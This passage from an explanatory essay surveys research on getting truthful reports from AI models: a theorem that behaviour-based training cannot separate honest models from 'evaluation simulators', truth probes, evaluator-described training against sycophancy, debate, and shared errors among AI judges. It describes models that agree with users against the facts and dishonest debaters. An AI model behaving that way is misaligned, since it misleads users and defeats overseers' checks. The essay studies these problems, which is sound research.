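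This follows almost directly from the definition. Real models don't earn the highest possible score, and one might never learn a mistake that affects only 0.5% of its training cases. But learnable mistakes are common in approval training, since raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, and each such mistake rewards the model for saying something it has reason to think is false.

The impossibility theorem covers the first row, where the engineer makes no mistakes in training. Suppose the engineer would still misjudge some other code, such as a program in which an attacker has hidden a flaw. The honest model would label that program faulty, and the evaluation simulator would label it correct. Training did not distinguish between the two models, so it may produce either.

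The theorem assumes that the training method treats all robustly capable models equally. It shows that no such method can guarantee an honest model if it depends only on the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that dishonest models are likely, since a method that produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000 would still be consistent with the theorem.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Reporting whether code works could be simpler than reproducing all the habits of a particular engineer, so training may favor accurate reports. Some experiments support this hope. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models often made fewer mistakes than the weaker ones. The strong models still copied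 some of the mistakes, and Harris and colleagues expect a model to learn an error when a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, accounts for much of the reward.

Friedl and colleagues also make some assumptions that favour the developers. One is that the model and the people questioning it share a list of things to ask about, so a question about a "flaw" means the same to both. Another is that the evaluator has an accurate picture of how the world works and makes mistakes only for lack of information. Honesty would probably be harder to train without these assumptions, but the paper leaves that case to later work.

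### Looking for truth inside the model

The theorem covers only methods that judge a model by its behaviour, so one response is to examine the model's internal workings. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether a statement is true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained such probes on statements with known answers. The probes distinguished true sentences from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. If they were equally accurate on true and false sentences, their likelihood ratio would be between 2.4 and 4.9.

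People have to supply the labels, so this method has the same problem as the diamond example. If they label a popular misconception as true, a probe scores best by learning what people believe. Even if every label is right, the probe could learn either truth or common belief, because the two match on every sentence in its training data.

Burns and colleagues had proposed a way around this in 2022, which uses no labels at all. They take a statement S and its negation, and look for a pattern in the activations that gives them probabilities with a low value of

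loss = (p(S) + p(not S) − 1)² + min(p(S), p(not S))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. On average, the probes found this way were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers.

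But other things besides truth behave like this. If most gardeners believe that overwatering caused the yellow leaves, they also disbelieve the negation, so a probe for what gardeners believe would have a low loss too. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that when they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the prompts, the method tended to find Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

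Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised a more basic objection the same year. They found that probes that had learned to recognize true sentences often failed on negated versions of similar sentences. A probe that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" but misclassifies "Paris is not in Italy" has probably learned something other than truth.

The best evidence for probes comes from a direct test of the diamond problem. In 2024, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. They trained probes on the activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful settings, so the models' activations evidently still encoded the right answer when the output was wrong. On questions harder than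 those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%.

That is encouraging, because the probes succeeded on harder questions than those they were trained on. But the researchers still knew all the answers and had created the dishonesty themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations did well on implanted quirks but added nothing when the behaviour arose naturally. Probes may also do worse on dishonesty that researchers did not create.

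### Telling the model who is judging it

Harris and colleagues try to improve the training instead. During training, every prompt tells the model how good the feedback is by describing the evaluator, including any bias. When people later use the model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training. They hope the model will have learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator and will extend that pattern to the ideal one.

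They tried this on sums of one-digit numbers, where a user proposed an answer and the model judged whether it was correct. When the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so some evaluators gave more points for agreeing than for correcting the user. For the final test, the description put the evaluator's suggestibility at 0%, meaning s = 0.

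| Training | Agreed with wrong sums | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average combines two quite different outcomes. Three of the nine models trained with correct descriptions stayed sycophantic. If those three still agreed with about 47% of the wrong sums, the other six must have averaged about 9%. Someone who used the method without being able to check sums couldn't tell which kind of model they had.

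The model also got more help in the experiment than developers could give it in the diamond case. The reward depended on whether each sum was correct, and evaluators with a suggestibility below 1 gave a higher reward for correcting a wrong sum than for agreeing with it, so the training signal carried information about the truth as well as the bias. When no engineer can judge the code, there may be no evaluator whose feedback carries information about the truth.

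The second experiment used political questions. The researchers trained a small Llama model on responses with a known slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and described the slant in the prompt. When later asked for an unbiased answer, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same responses without descriptions. The original model scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often. So the descriptions prevented only part of the loss in even-handedness caused by the slanted training. The grader was an AI system from the same family as the model that had written the training responses, which may have affected the scores.

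An ideal evaluator is also hard to describe. The model could interpret a phrase such as "an evaluator who is never mistaken" to mean an evaluator who believes what people regard as obviously true.

### Do stated probabilities report what a model believes?

Asking a model to report its beliefs assumes that it has some. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether language models behave as if they have beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which way the result of a social science experiment would go.

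For each case, a model answered 16 questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. For example, a model might be told that missing a case of kidney disease was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could accept a bet at two-to-one odds. To get the best average outcome, the model should act in either example whenever the probability is above one third.

The researchers then assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes followed

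log odds of yes = α + β × log odds of z

where α reflects how readily the model says yes to that question and β how closely its answer follows its belief. If a model has no stable belief about a patient, no value of z will predict its answers well. For the most capable models, z predicted decisions the researchers had held back, ranking pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent. Many of them wanted a higher probability before acting when a decision was worded as a bet.

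For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. An observer who wants to predict how a capable model will act on a question can therefore ask it for the probability of the event.

However, the finding concerns whether a model's answers fit together, not whether they are honest. An evaluation simulator would easily pass this test. If it based every answer on its estimate of what a doctor would conclude, z would be the doctor's belief, and the stated probability would summarize that belief very well. The models also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. In the Werewolf cases, each model played someone who wanted the werewolf found.

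The researchers also found that a model's belief can depend on the conversation. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A reader who asks once gets an answer based on one piece of reasoning, and might get a noticeably different number in a new conversation.

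### Debate in front of a weaker judge

A reader who can't find a flaw in a program may still be able to confirm one when somebody points to the line. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, relies on this idea. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that wins. They hoped that maintaining a lie would be harder than exposing one. A single system that writes both sides of an explanation can choose a weak objection, whereas a debater that misses a strong objection loses.

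In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges picked the right answer out of two 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. If judges were equally accurate whichever answer was right, a human verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 7.3 with the debate and 1.5 without it. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, though one might fear the opposite from the experiments in which a single model argued without an opponent.

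These judges had more to rely on than the diamond's owners do. The debaters could quote from the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could trust at least part of the evidence.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year, including mathematics and programming, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate worked better than having one model argue for an answer assigned at random. It was also clearly better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. The company's security flaw is closer to the second kind of task, because the company's engineers can read every line of the program and still not see what is wrong.

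Debate also has a theoretical weakness. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 200-step argument that a program is safe, and each step looks reasonable. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, and the judge then has no reason to prefer the honest side. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 after watching people debate physics questions. Later proposals change the rules to make it harder to win with such arguments, but they depend on further assumptions about what the honest debater can compute.

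Debate also does not correct a mistake that both debaters make. Two copies of a model that has learned a popular misconception may argue about it at length, but neither will have learned the fact that would refute it.

### When models agree

Readers often ask several models the same question and take agreement as confirmation. This would be reasonable if the models made their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three such models supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. All three would support a true claim 51.2% of the time and a false one 0.8% of the time. Their agreement would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 64 and should raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to about 98%.

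Now suppose that three quarters of each model's mistakes come from misconceptions that all three share. Each model still supports 20% of the false claims, but all three now support the same false claim about 15% of the time. The ratio falls to 51.2 ÷ 15, or about 3.4, compared with 4 for a single model's support. Agreement among three of these models is therefore slightly weaker evidence than support from one, because the claims all three support are mostly either true or based on a shared misconception.

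Actual models share many of their mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. In one large set of results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three equally tempting wrong options, they would match 33% of the time by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because people also find certain wrong answers more tempting than others.

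Models can share preferences as well as mistakes. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models the goal and current results of a machine-learning project and asked which of two directions to pursue next. They built 80 such choices from 19 recent papers. The models often disagreed with the original researchers' choices, and several models shared some of these disagreements, tending to favour scaling up a result or generalizing it. The original choices weren't necessarily right, but a researcher who got the same answer from three models might have learned only which kinds of direction language models tend to choose.

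Shared weaknesses are a particular problem when one model checks another. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a similar weakness in activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other's fixation but often missed its own. A company that builds its checker from the model it wants to check could have the same problem.

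Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because when two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong. A reader who couldn't have found the mistake then knows to look for one.

### Can an AI judge tell good research from bad?

If a reader can't judge an explanation, another model might be able to do it for them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* on proposals for AI safety research, where it can take months to learn whether an idea is good. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them.

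At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues who had scored the same pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. So the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% among preferences that researchers were confident about.

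The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, according to the project. The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model about 41%.

A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so only Fable 5 did better than guessing, and only narrowly. The human figure is uncertain too. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the project combined scores from different people. Agreement was 83% where the same person had scored both, but there were only 50 such pairs.

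Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore doesn't seem to be enough for this kind of judgement.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions in their rubric not to focus on this. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the models were partly judging how well each proposal delivered what the person had asked for.

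TASTE has no experiments to settle which proposals were good, so its right answers are the opinions of ten researchers. A model could score 100% by predicting what they would prefer, which is what an evaluation simulator does. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose a point whenever it was right and they were wrong.
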